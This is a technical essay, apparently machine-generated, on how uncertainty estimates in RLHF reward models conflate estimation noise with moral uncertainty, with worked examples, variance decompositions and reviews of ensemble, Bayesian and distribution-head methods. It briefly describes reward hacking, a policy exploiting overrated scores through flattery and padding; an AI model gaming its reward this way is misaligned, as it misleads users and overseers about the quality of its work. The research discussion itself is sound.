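# Estimation noise and moral uncertainty in learned reward models

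## What a reward model learns and the two ways it can be unsure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Its central part is a reward model, a learned function that takes a request and a possible reply and returns a number, the reward. Developers first fit the reward model to human judgements, then train the AI system to produce replies that score highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the method as a way to train for goals that are hard to specify. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often reward correct answers directly. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is good, so for such requests developers still use a learned score in place of human judgement.

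A reward model's score can be uncertain for two different reasons. The data behind it are limited and contain mistakes, and people may not know what makes a reply good even when they have all the facts. Many methods for making training more cautious combine both kinds of uncertainty into a single number, the variance of the reward. Whether this does any harm depends on how the method uses that number.

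### From labels to scores, and from scores to behaviour

A reward model learns from preference labels, each of which records one person's judgement that one reply is better than another. A labeller, often a contract worker with a long document of instructions, reads a request and two replies to it and picks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used in early work, with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce the answer to a plain choice between the two replies before they fit the model, which discards most of this detail. The preferred reply isn't necessarily good, because both replies may be wrong and the labeller may have picked the one that was less wrong.

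To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every reply i has a hidden strength p_i, always positive, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change them. A score of 5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other replies to the same request.

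Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the labeller's choice. If the chosen reply was already 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely change, but if it was 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13 and they change a lot.

Developers then train the AI system itself, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: a rule that gives every possible reply to a request some probability. Training tries to maximise

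average reward − β × (divergence from the starting policy).

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β gives it more freedom to increase reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact form of the ideal solution, in which the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If two replies were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1 point, the higher-scoring reply ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1 and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1.

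An error of one point in the reward score can almost entirely determine what a system does. Training makes this worse because it searches for high scores, and some replies score highly only because the reward model overrates them. Flattery and padding are familiar results. A standard reward model returns a single score with no margin of error, so the score doesn't show which replies it has overrated.

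### Estimation noise

Estimation noise is error in an estimated reward that comes from limited data, labellers' slips or randomness in training. More data of the same kind would shrink it. Suppose that in the long run 70 per cent of labels would favour one reply over another. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between their scores is 0.85. An estimate of that gap from a hundred labels will typically be off by about 0.22, and one from ten thousand by about 0.02.

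Real reward models have a harder job than this, because in training they must score replies that nobody has labelled. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that scores on open datasets varied widely between identically configured reward models. It attributes this partly to the amount of training data, typically hundreds of thousands of pairs, which is far less than a language model learns from.

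Developers usually use this variation to measure estimation noise. They train an ensemble of reward models for the same job, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, and treat the differences between their scores as uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such techniques, calls ensembles the predominant approach and says the aim is to measure uncertainty that arises from limited preference data.

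It is hard to say how much of the noise comes from slips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of faulty labels in public datasets anywhere from a small fraction to nearly 50 per cent. The upper figure is startling, because if half of all labels were wrong at random, the data would contain no information. Its accuracy also depends on how well the procedure behind it distinguishes faulty labels from honest minority opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labellers can disagree because of slips, preferences made up on the spot or settled values.

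### Moral uncertainty

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney distinguishes uncertainty about facts from what he calls "purely moral" uncertainty. In his factual example, someone is unsure whether the substance about to go into a friend's coffee is sweetener or arsenic. In his moral example, a man with a dreadful haircut asks a friend for an opinion. The friend knows all the relevant facts (the haircut is dreadful, a kind word would please the man, and he will never find out) but may still be unsure whether a white lie is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* draws the same distinction and reserves the term "moral uncertainty" for uncertainty about fundamental moral principles.

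Philosophers describe the friend's position in terms of moral views, credences and choiceworthiness. A moral view, which they more often call a moral theory, is a complete way of valuing options. The white lie is probably the better option on a view that counts only people's welfare, but not on one that puts honesty first. Credence is a person's degree of belief in a view, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for choosing an option are according to one view. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, represent a moral view as a function from actions to real numbers, with the credences in all the views adding up to 1. They point out that credences can stand for one person's confidence or for the shares of a population that endorse each view. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, although everyone in an evenly split population may be certain of their own view.

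Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) applied this vocabulary to machine learning in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They gave each moral view its own choiceworthiness function, analogous to the reward function in ordinary training, and left the credences to be set by the system's designer or through a survey of the people affected.

Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that this kind of uncertainty affects what a person ought to do. They hold that the true moral principles determine this, whatever the person believes. The usual reply is that nobody knows which principles are true, and people have to decide anyway. Whoever chooses what a reward model should reward has to decide without that knowledge too.

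One way to distinguish estimation noise from moral uncertainty in a reward model is to ask whether unlimited labels of the same kind would remove the uncertainty. They would remove estimation noise, but moral uncertainty could remain. Two cases from Tarsney show why. In the first, the narrator has tickets to a big game and vaguely remembers promising to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house that afternoon. A record of the conversation would settle whether he promised. In the second, he knows that he agreed by text message while in hospital on a strong painkiller. He does not know whether a promise made in that state binds him, and rereading the message would not settle it.

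The test needs a supplement. Labellers may favour longer answers because they look more helpful, a bias that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common errors in preference data. Ten times as many labels from the same people would contain the same bias. The resulting error survives the test but has nothing to do with ethics, since anyone who knew enough about how the labellers worked could correct it. Uncertainty that survives the test is moral only if it concerns what is valuable or right and would remain even if every fact and label were known.

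Engineers divide uncertainty differently. They call it epistemic if more data would reduce it, and aleatoric if it reflects scatter in the data themselves. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), for example, treats genuine disagreement between labellers as aleatoric. A credence divided between two moral views fits neither term well. Like epistemic uncertainty, it is a lack of knowledge, but more labels might not reduce it.

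### One request and three replies

Suppose a user asks an AI system to write a letter comforting a bereaved friend, and to leave out the fact that an earlier visit to the doctor would probably have saved the friend's husband. Developers ask their systems to handle such conflicts. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic sets high standards of honesty and also asks for good judgement in situations of "moral uncertainty and disagreement". Suppose also that the designer has a credence of 0.5 in a view about welfare and 0.5 in a view about honesty. The system could give any of three replies.

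Reply A is unfamiliar in kind, such as a letter written as a fable. Both views value it at 5, so it raises no moral dispute. But labellers have seen very few replies like it, and the estimate has a noise variance of 4, or a typical error of 2 points in either direction.

Reply B is the letter written as the user asked. Labellers have judged thousands of similar letters, so there is almost no noise in the estimates of its value. Reply B's value is 7 on the welfare view and 3 on the honesty view.

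Reply C is safe and plain, a few sentences of condolence. Its value is 4.5 on both views, again with almost no noise.

An ordinary reward model does not output a separate value for each moral view, so the example assumes that someone has worked these values out. It also assumes that a point on the welfare view is worth as much as a point on the honesty view, which many philosophers would dispute.

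| Reply | Welfare view | Honesty view | Mean | Noise variance | Moral variance | Lumped variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5 | about 0 | 4 | about 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | about 0 | 0 | about 0 |

Noise variance is the spread in a reply's estimated value with the moral view held fixed. Moral variance is the spread in value across moral views, weighted by credence. Lumped variance combines the two into one number, here their sum. For reply B, the mean is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5. Each view lies 2 points from that mean, so the moral variance is 0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 2² = 4. Reply A also has a mean of 5, because both views give it that value. It has the same lumped variance as reply B, but all of it comes from noise.

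The two kinds of uncertainty can even produce identical scores. In an ensemble of ten reward models, five might give reply A a 7 and five might give it a 3 because chance led them to extrapolate differently from thin data. Reply B might get the same scores because half of the models learned from labellers who care mostly about welfare and half from labellers who care mostly about honesty. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell which kind of uncertainty was behind each reply's scores.

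Yet more data would affect the two replies very differently. On each moral view, reply A has a definite value that may differ from the estimate. It might be 7 or 3, and ten thousand more labels on fables would reveal it. More labels on letters like reply B would confirm what the designer already knows, and neither moral view assigns reply B its mean value of 5.

Several published methods still use only the mean and the variance. Hahami and colleagues analyse one, introduced by Coste and co-workers, that summarises an ensemble's disagreement only by its variance. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, deliberately combines disagreement within an ensemble and variability among annotators into one reliability signal that adjusts the reward during training. With random noise of 10 to 30 per cent in the annotations, Singha reports almost no safety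 violations, while the comparison methods got steadily worse. This random noise is estimation noise by construction, so the result doesn't show how the method would treat annotators who differ because they value different things.

Replies A and B both have a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so a method that uses only those two numbers treats them identically. Does it get either reply wrong, and if so, which one?

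## How one variance comes to hold both kinds of uncertainty

The bereavement letter example assigned replies A and B a variance of 4. In a real system, developers have to compute the variance, and there are three common ways to do it. In each, they vary something, hold the rest fixed and measure the resulting spread in the reward. What they vary determines whether the variance includes moral uncertainty.

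### What varies and what stays fixed

To build an ensemble, developers train K reward models, collect their scores r_1 to r_K for a reply, and compute

variance = [(r_1 − r̄)² + … + (r_K − r̄)²] / (K − 1),

where r̄ is the average score. The random start of each model varies, as does the order in which it sees the data and sometimes the sample of data it gets. The pool of labellers, their instructions and the Bradley-Terry formula are the same for every member. To save money, many developers also give all the members a common language model and vary only the final layers. A cheaper relative, Monte Carlo dropout, uses one network and switches off a random part of it at each pass, so that repeated passes give different scores.

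A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. The language model turns a request and a reply into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Instead of settling on one set of weights, the method keeps a probability distribution over them. The embedding stays fixed, and the variance measures how much the reward changes as the weights range over their distribution. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, it is

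variance = zᵀ H⁻¹ z, with H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all labelled pairs.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected replies, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ means a narrower range of weights before any data arrive. Each comparison adds to H, which lowers the variance most in the directions where the compared replies differ.

Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged, so for a given embedding, this variance depends on which replies labellers compared, not on which they preferred. It is the same whether labellers were unanimous or evenly split. To save computation, the formula leaves out a weight that the full version gives each pair, which is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and about 0.1 when they are 2 points apart. Including the weights hardly helps, because a pair that divides labellers evenly ends up with nearly equal scores, so it gets the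 higher weight and lowers the variance further.

A distribution head is a final layer with two outputs, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so the network itself returns a spread. The network's parameters stay fixed, and the model treats the reward as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

### The law of total variance

Suppose someone had a full account of the uncertainty about a reply's value V. It would contain a credence c_m in each moral view m and, for each view, an estimate with its own mean μ_m and its own noise variance. Let μ be the credence-weighted average of the means. By the law of total variance,

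Var(V) = Σ c_m Var(V | m) + Σ c_m (μ_m − μ)².

The first sum is the credence-weighted average of the noise variances, the second is the moral variance, and the total is the lumped variance. To derive the law, split each deviation from the overall mean into two parts, V − μ = (V − μ_m) + (μ_m − μ), then square it and take the average. The cross term drops out because V − μ_m averages zero within any one view. For the two replies this gives

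Reply A: (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0²) = 4 + 0 = 4

Reply B: (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × (−2)²) = 0 + 4 = 4.

A letter that was both unfamiliar and disputed would have both kinds of uncertainty. If its value were 7 on the welfare view with a noise variance of 4, and 3 on the honesty view with a noise variance of 1, the lumped variance would be 6.5, with 2.5 from noise and 4 from the disagreement between the views.

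The two terms change for different reasons. If further reflection raised the designer's credence in the welfare view to 0.9, reply B's mean would rise to 6.6 and its moral variance would fall to 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 3.6² = 1.44. Reply A's variance would still be 4, and only more labels would reduce it.

Applying the law of total variance across moral views requires a mean and a noise variance for each view. Ensembles, Bayesian last layers and distribution heads provide neither. But the law holds for any way of dividing up the possibilities, and engineers usually divide them by something other than moral view.

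### Aleatoric, epistemic, and where a moral dispute ends up

Engineers put the parameters of the model, θ, where the moral view stood:

Var(V) = (average over θ of Var(V | θ)) + (variance over θ of the mean of V given θ).

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter that would remain even if we knew the right parameters. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which appears as disagreement between plausible parameter settings. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) describes how to estimate both for predicted rewards. Several networks each return a mean and a spread. The average spread is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

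The designer's hesitation between welfare and honesty belongs in neither term, because it is neither scatter in the data nor missing knowledge about θ. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes a related distinction. It describes epistemic uncertainty as unwanted, but some uncertainty from conflicting norms and changing values as essential to the ethical use of language models.

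The usual split has no category for moral uncertainty, so where it ends up depends on how developers collect data. Suppose labellers rate reply B directly, and those who prioritise welfare give it a 7 while those who prioritise honesty give it a 3. Developers train ten networks on plenty of these ratings, and each network outputs a mean and a variance.

| Ratings that the networks learn from | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
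|---|---|---|
| Both groups in equal numbers, pooled for every network | 4 | 0 |
| Welfare-minded labellers for five networks, honesty-minded labellers for the other five | 0 | 4 |
| Labellers whose instructions say to give a 3 to any letter that omits an important fact | 0 | 0 |

The designer's credences are the same in every row. With fewer ratings, the 4 in the second row would also include some estimation noise.

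Even the pooled case can lose its aleatoric part when the labels are pairwise choices instead of ratings. *RewardUQ* adopts the common assumption that one definite reward function underlies all the labels and that the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the variation in them. The reward itself then has only epistemic uncertainty. If a welfare-minded labeller and an honesty-minded labeller choose differently, the model treats their choices as two random draws from the same distribution.

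### What unlimited labels would leave behind

Suppose labellers compare reply B with the plain reply C, which is worth 4.5 on both views, and each labeller chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the values of his or her own view. Welfare-minded labellers value B 2.5 points above C and choose it 92 per cent of the time. Honesty-minded labellers value B 1.5 points below C and choose it 18 per cent of the time. If the groups are equally large, labellers choose B in 55 per cent of the comparisons.

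For this pair, the training loss is lowest when the model's probability matches that 55 per cent, which requires a gap of 0.21 between the scores. Given enough labels and flexibility, every member of an ensemble converges on that gap. With a million labels on the pair for each member, each estimate would typically be off by about 0.002. The variance of the gap vanishes, but the designer still doesn't know whether the letter should leave out the fact. A gap of 0.21 is also wrong on both views, since the gap is 2.5 on one and −1.5 on the other. It differs from their average, 0.5, because pooling the labels averages percentages rather than scores.

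The variance from a Bayesian last layer vanishes too, provided the comparisons cover all the ways replies can differ. In practice, the variance from an ensemble may not vanish. Charpentier and colleagues require that an agent become more epistemically confident the longer it trains in one environment, but they find no explicit evidence that ensemble estimates meet this requirement. Dropout estimates provably need not become more confident with training. Variance that remains after a lot of data may therefore come from the estimation method and have nothing to do with ethics.

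### What a distribution head picks up

A distribution head that learns from pooled ratings keeps its spread as ratings accumulate. For reply B, the variance settles at 4. But it would also settle at 4 for a letter that every labeller considered worth 5, if they carelessly entered 7 half the time and 3 the other half. With more data, these slips would average out of the estimated mean, where they count as estimation noise. Their scatter would remain in σ², along with any difference in the labellers' values.

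Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, built such a head on language models with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on a public dataset of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, and it returns a mean and a spread for each quality. They call the sum of the variances aleatoric uncertainty, which they say covers differences between people and changes in one person's mood and context. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they train three such models and take the largest gap between any two of their rewards. They treat high uncertainty of either kind as a sign that a score is unreliable, and filter out or penalise such scores when they train a policy.

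To test the measures on material unlike the training data, they used multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 233 × 6124, because language models were known to be poor at arithmetic. The gaps between the three models grew, as they should. But the spread from the distribution head was also much larger than for familiar conversations. Labellers have little reason to disagree about a product, and all three answers printed in the paper are correct. The head was evidently responding to unfamiliar material, which the ensemble is supposed to detect.

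The spread also depends on the loss function. Lou and colleagues tried two on the same ratings. Under maximum likelihood, which makes the observed ratings as probable as possible, the spread stays at a reasonable size. The other loss draws a score at random from the model's distribution and penalises its squared distance from the actual rating R. The average penalty is (μ − R)² + σ², so a smaller σ always reduces it, however much the labellers disagree, and σ fell to about 0.01. Yet this version ranked replies better. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, it scored 92.9 against 91.7 with one base model and 89.9 against 87.6 with another. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would therefore get the one whose spread carries almost no information about disagreement.

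In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) learn a distribution of scores for each reply from pairwise choices alone. They average the Bradley-Terry probability over the two replies' distributions, so a wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent. A reply whose mean score is 2 points higher has a predicted 88 per cent chance of winning if neither score has any spread, and about 73 per cent if each has a variance of 4. They measure a reply's uncertainty by the average overlap between its distribution and those of many others, because a spread of 10 hardly matters when scores lie thousands of points apart.

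When Sun and colleagues reversed a random share of the training labels, their uncertainty measure rose with that share, peaked near one half, and then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences. When they gave the model unfamiliar material (mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese), the measure was 48 to 110 per cent higher than for ordinary chat. They count it as a strength that one number detects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but this is a weakness for anyone who wants to know why a score is uncertain. Neither test involved labellers with different values, so how the measure responds to a moral dispute is unknown.

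Even one person's labels can vary for reasons other than mistakes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares moral decisions by people and language models, argues that a person's indecision can signal an unresolved moral conflict. A labeller who prefers the white lie on Monday and the truth on Tuesday may therefore have made no mistake on either day.

### Why one variance per reply is not enough

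Training moves probability from some replies to others, so the uncertainty that matters is about the differences between their rewards. For two replies i and j,

Var(r_i − r_j) = Var(r_i) + Var(r_j) − 2 Cov(r_i, r_j).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two rewards tend to be too high or too low together. A moral view usually affects the rewards of many replies at once, which makes the covariance large. Three comparisons show the effect, using replies whose rewards each have a variance of 4.

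- Reply B against a second letter that leaves out the same fact and is also worth 7 or 3. Whichever view is right, both letters move together, so the covariance is 4 and the variance of the difference is 0. The designer can choose between them without settling the moral question.
- Two fables whose estimates have unrelated errors. The covariance is 0 and the variance of the difference is 8.
- Reply B against a letter that gently mentions the fact, and is worth 3 on the welfare view and 7 on the honesty view. The covariance is −4 and the variance of the difference is 16.

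*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) gives the general formula. If d is the list of changes that training makes to the replies' probabilities, the variance of the estimated improvement is dᵀΣd, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. The paper's theory allows any covariances, but its experiments estimate only the variances and set the covariances to zero. With that shortcut, all three comparisons above would have a variance of 8.

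They also measured how far the two kinds of variance diverge. They trained ten reward models with identical settings on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs and had them score replies on a scale from 1 to 20. For each request in four test sets, they computed the variance across the ten models of the better reply's score and of the gap between the better and worse replies' scores.

| Variance across the ten models | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
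|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better reply's score, mean | 4.22 | 4.95 | 5.56 | 4.71 |
| Better reply's score, median | 3.81 | 4.53 | 5.14 | 4.44 |
| Gap between the replies, mean | 2.37 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the replies, median | 1.38 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The medians for single replies, from 3.81 to 5.14, correspond to typical differences of about 2 points, but these mostly do not carry over to choices between replies, where they would be alarming. If the worse replies vary as much as the better ones, unrelated errors would give the gaps a mean variance between 8 and 11. The actual figures are lower, and imply a correlation between the two replies' scores of about 0.7 on Chat and 0.99 on Reasoning. One likely cause is that adding a constant to all of a model's scores does not change its Bradley-Terry loss. *RewardUQ* warns that such offsets can inflate an ensemble's spread, and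 adds a term to the loss that keeps scores centred on zero.

Safety has the highest variance for single replies, but the variance of the gaps is higher for ordinary chat than for safety. Neither result shows which topics are morally divisive. All ten models learned from the same labels, so no difference in values could make one model differ from another. The models also shared most of their network. Banerjee and colleagues trained one model, froze its language-model base and then trained ten final layers on top of it, with 20,480 adjustable numbers in all. Their figures measure the noise from training those final layers, which is only part of the estimation noise in a reward model.

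The high correlations also show that covariance cannot be used to test for moral uncertainty. Noise can make the scores of different replies move together too, either through a shared offset or because a model that scores one fable wrongly scores all of them wrongly.

### Entropy as a measure of moral uncertainty

Some researchers look for moral uncertainty in a language model's own answers instead of in reward scores. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, gave 32 open models dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. They used 1,000 scenarios for each of nine themes, such as the victims' ages or the number of lives at stake, and recorded the probability p that a model gave to each answer. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for two options runs from 0 bits when one answer is certain to 1 bit when both are equally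 likely. From it they computed three quantities:

- total entropy, the entropy of the average p across scenarios;
- conditional entropy, the average across scenarios of the entropy of p;
- mutual information, the total entropy minus the conditional entropy.

They then applied dropout to the models' attention layers, at rates of 5 and 10 per cent, while the models were answering. Total entropy and mutual information rose, but conditional entropy hardly changed. They also compared the models' preferences with people's preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey about the same kind of dilemma. At the 10 per cent rate, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human answers. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can make models' moral decisions more like people's.

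The problem is that this study averages over scenarios, whereas the usual method keeps the question fixed and averages over different parameters or dropout patterns. In the usual method, mutual information therefore measures how much plausible versions of the model disagree. In this study, a model that gives the first answer with certainty in half the scenarios and the second with certainty in the other half has a total entropy of 1 bit and a conditional entropy of 0. Its mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value, even though it has no uncertainty about any scenario. A model that gives both answers a 50 per cent chance every time has a mutual information of 0. The rise in mutual information under dropout means that the models' answers came to depend more on the scenario. Their uncertainty within each scenario, a more natural candidate for moral uncertainty, stayed about the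 same on average.

Conditional entropy would be hard to interpret as well. A model may give two answers equal probability because different moral views favour different answers, because it processes the scenario badly, or because the outcomes are equally good on every view. Kwon and colleagues found that confidence varied more between models than between themes. People strongly prefer to save more lives and are much less sure whether it matters that the car has to swerve, whereas most of the models were about equally confident on both. They infer that a model's architecture and training largely determine its moral uncertainty, but an equally good explanation is that the measure has little to do with moral uncertainty. Kwon and colleagues also caution that a better score does not guarantee better alignment, and that dropout can make the match with people worse on themes such as age and species.

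*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence that entropy reflects something about the cases. Four models repeatedly judged 2,939 everyday moral conflicts and then judged nearly 30,000 altered versions. The more a model's verdicts varied on the original case, the more often an alteration flipped them, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. Even the highest correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The pattern also fits both kinds of uncertainty, because a verdict may flip easily when good reasons favour each side or when the model's judgement is erratic.

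### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble's variance measures disagreement, so an error common to every member adds nothing to it. Write the score from member k as

r_k = true value + s + e_k,

where s is the shared error and e_k is the member's own. Since s is the same for everyone, it cancels out of the variance. Suppose labellers overrate long letters by 2 points, and a padded letter is really worth 5. Ten models trained on their labels might all score it between 6.9 and 7.1. The variance is then about 0.01 at most, although the error is as large as the typical error for reply A.

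Members that have more in common share more of their error. The ten final layers in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues all work from one representation of each reply. If that representation does not distinguish padding from thoroughness, none of the ten layers can. Using different base models would help with this problem, but not with a bias in the labels. Testing against new labels from the same sort of people would not expose that bias either, because a model that overrates long answers exactly as those people do will look accurate.

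Members can share a moral assumption in the same way. Suppose the instructions tell every labeller to treat the omission of an important fact as a serious fault. All ten models will score reply B near 3, and the variance of their scores will be close to 0. The designer still has a credence of 0.5 in a view on which reply B is worth 7. By the law of total variance, the reply's variance is still 4, and the ensemble detects none of it.

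## What preference data can and cannot tell apart

Suppose 70 per cent of labels favour one reply over another. Every labeller might lean slightly towards that reply and choose it 70 per cent of the time, in which case all the variation in the labels is noise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. Alternatively, 70 per cent of labellers might firmly favour the reply and 30 per cent firmly oppose it, so that all the variation comes from differences between people. If each person labels the pair once, both cases produce the same data. Collecting more labels would make the 70 per cent estimate more precise but wouldn't show which case is true.

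Asking each labeller the same question twice distinguishes firm preferences from inconsistent ones. A labeller who chooses one of two replies 70 per cent of the time gives matching answers with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while a labeller with a firm preference always does. A hundred labellers of the first kind would produce 58 matching pairs, give or take 5, instead of 100.

### The repeated-label test

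*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out in general what preference data can reveal. It also considers the possibility that some labellers have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice. Four different situations can all yield 70 per cent, so a single percentage is not enough to distinguish them.

| Situation behind the 70 per cent | Same person gives matching answers | Would press a "no preference" button |
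|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards the reply | 58% | 0% |
| 70% firmly for, 30% firmly against | 100% | 0% |
| 40% firmly for, 60% with no preference | 70% | 60% |
| Half choose it 95% of the time, half 45% | about 70% | 0% |

To measure the part of the disagreement that persists, count a choice of the reply as +1 and a choice against it as −1, and let m be one person's average answer over many repeats. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance of m from person to person, and prove that

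P(two different people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = τ / 2.

Two people disagree 42 per cent of the time in every row of the table. When one person answers the same question twice, the answers differ 42 per cent of the time in the first row and never in the second, so the gap between the two rates is 0 in the first row and 42 points in the second. The last two rows have almost the same gap, and only the "no preference" button distinguishes them. Without repeated questions or such a button, any test for distinguishing two of these situations must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

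In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues combined 512 single labels per comparison with up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers that allowed abstention. This was enough to sort comparisons reliably into those with mostly noise, those with lasting differences between people, and those where many people had no preference. Single labels alone did little better than chance. The simulated labellers answered afresh each time, but a real labeller who remembers the first answer may repeat it, which would make noise look like a firm preference.

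Even a perfect repeated-label test only shows whether labellers give the same answers over time, and they can do so for reasons unrelated to their values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of two labellers who interpret "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers next month, although clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

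Discarding inconsistent labellers is risky too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging over fewer people would move the ratings somewhat anyway, but they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, which they interpret as biased noise. People with certain values may also have found the questions harder, in which case the filter removed some of those values along with the noise.

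### Recovering groups from many comparisons

Several comparisons together can reveal more than a single comparison can. In the bereavement example, suppose again that half the labellers judge by welfare and half by honesty, each with Bradley-Terry noise. Together, the labellers split evenly between the fable (reply A) and the letter that leaves out the fact (reply B), and choose A over the plain reply C 62 per cent of the time. If a single set of scores produced these choices, A and B would have equal scores, and B would also beat C 62 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 55 per cent, because the two groups score the replies differently.

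With enough replies, such mismatches can identify the groups. For n replies, a model with two groups has 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 score gaps for each group and the share of labellers in one of them. The data supply n(n − 1)/2 percentages. Four replies give 6 percentages for 7 unknowns, and five give 10 for 9, so the method needs at least five replies to the same request. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that two Bradley-Terry groups are generically identifiable, meaning that exact percentages determine both groups' scores except in special cases that have probability zero if the scores are drawn at random. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts this with strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. One exception occurs when the two groups have identical values, because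 no data can then show how large each group is. Groups with nearly identical values are identifiable in principle, but separating them takes a great many labels.

Rankings carry more information than pairwise comparisons, but *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016), which uses an extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, proves that even complete rankings of three alternatives cannot determine two groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) reports that with four or more alternatives, a ranked top three is enough, and so are single choices of the best from sets of two, three and four.

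*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, and that this requires rankings of at least three replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar result as a reason to collect labels with three or more possible answers. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding because it assumes exactly two groups that both follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Without that assumption, the 55 per cent could also come from a single group that answers more noisily when it compares B with C. Many preference datasets also contain only two replies per request, so developers would have to assume that each group's values carry over from one request to another.

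### What a single score learns from mixed values

Most developers fit one score per reply. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what this score measures when labellers have different values. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or a passing mood.

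Let p(a, c) be the share of labels that prefer reply a to reply c, and suppose labellers compare every pair equally often. When the training loss is at its minimum, no small change to any score can reduce it further. Leaving aside a small term that keeps scores from growing too large, this requires for every reply a that

Σ_c 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a per round of comparisons, and the right side is the number a actually gets. If we also give each reply half a win for a comparison with itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of the score for every reply, so a reply with more wins must have a higher score. The reward model therefore ranks replies by their average share of wins, which is called the Borda count after an old voting rule.

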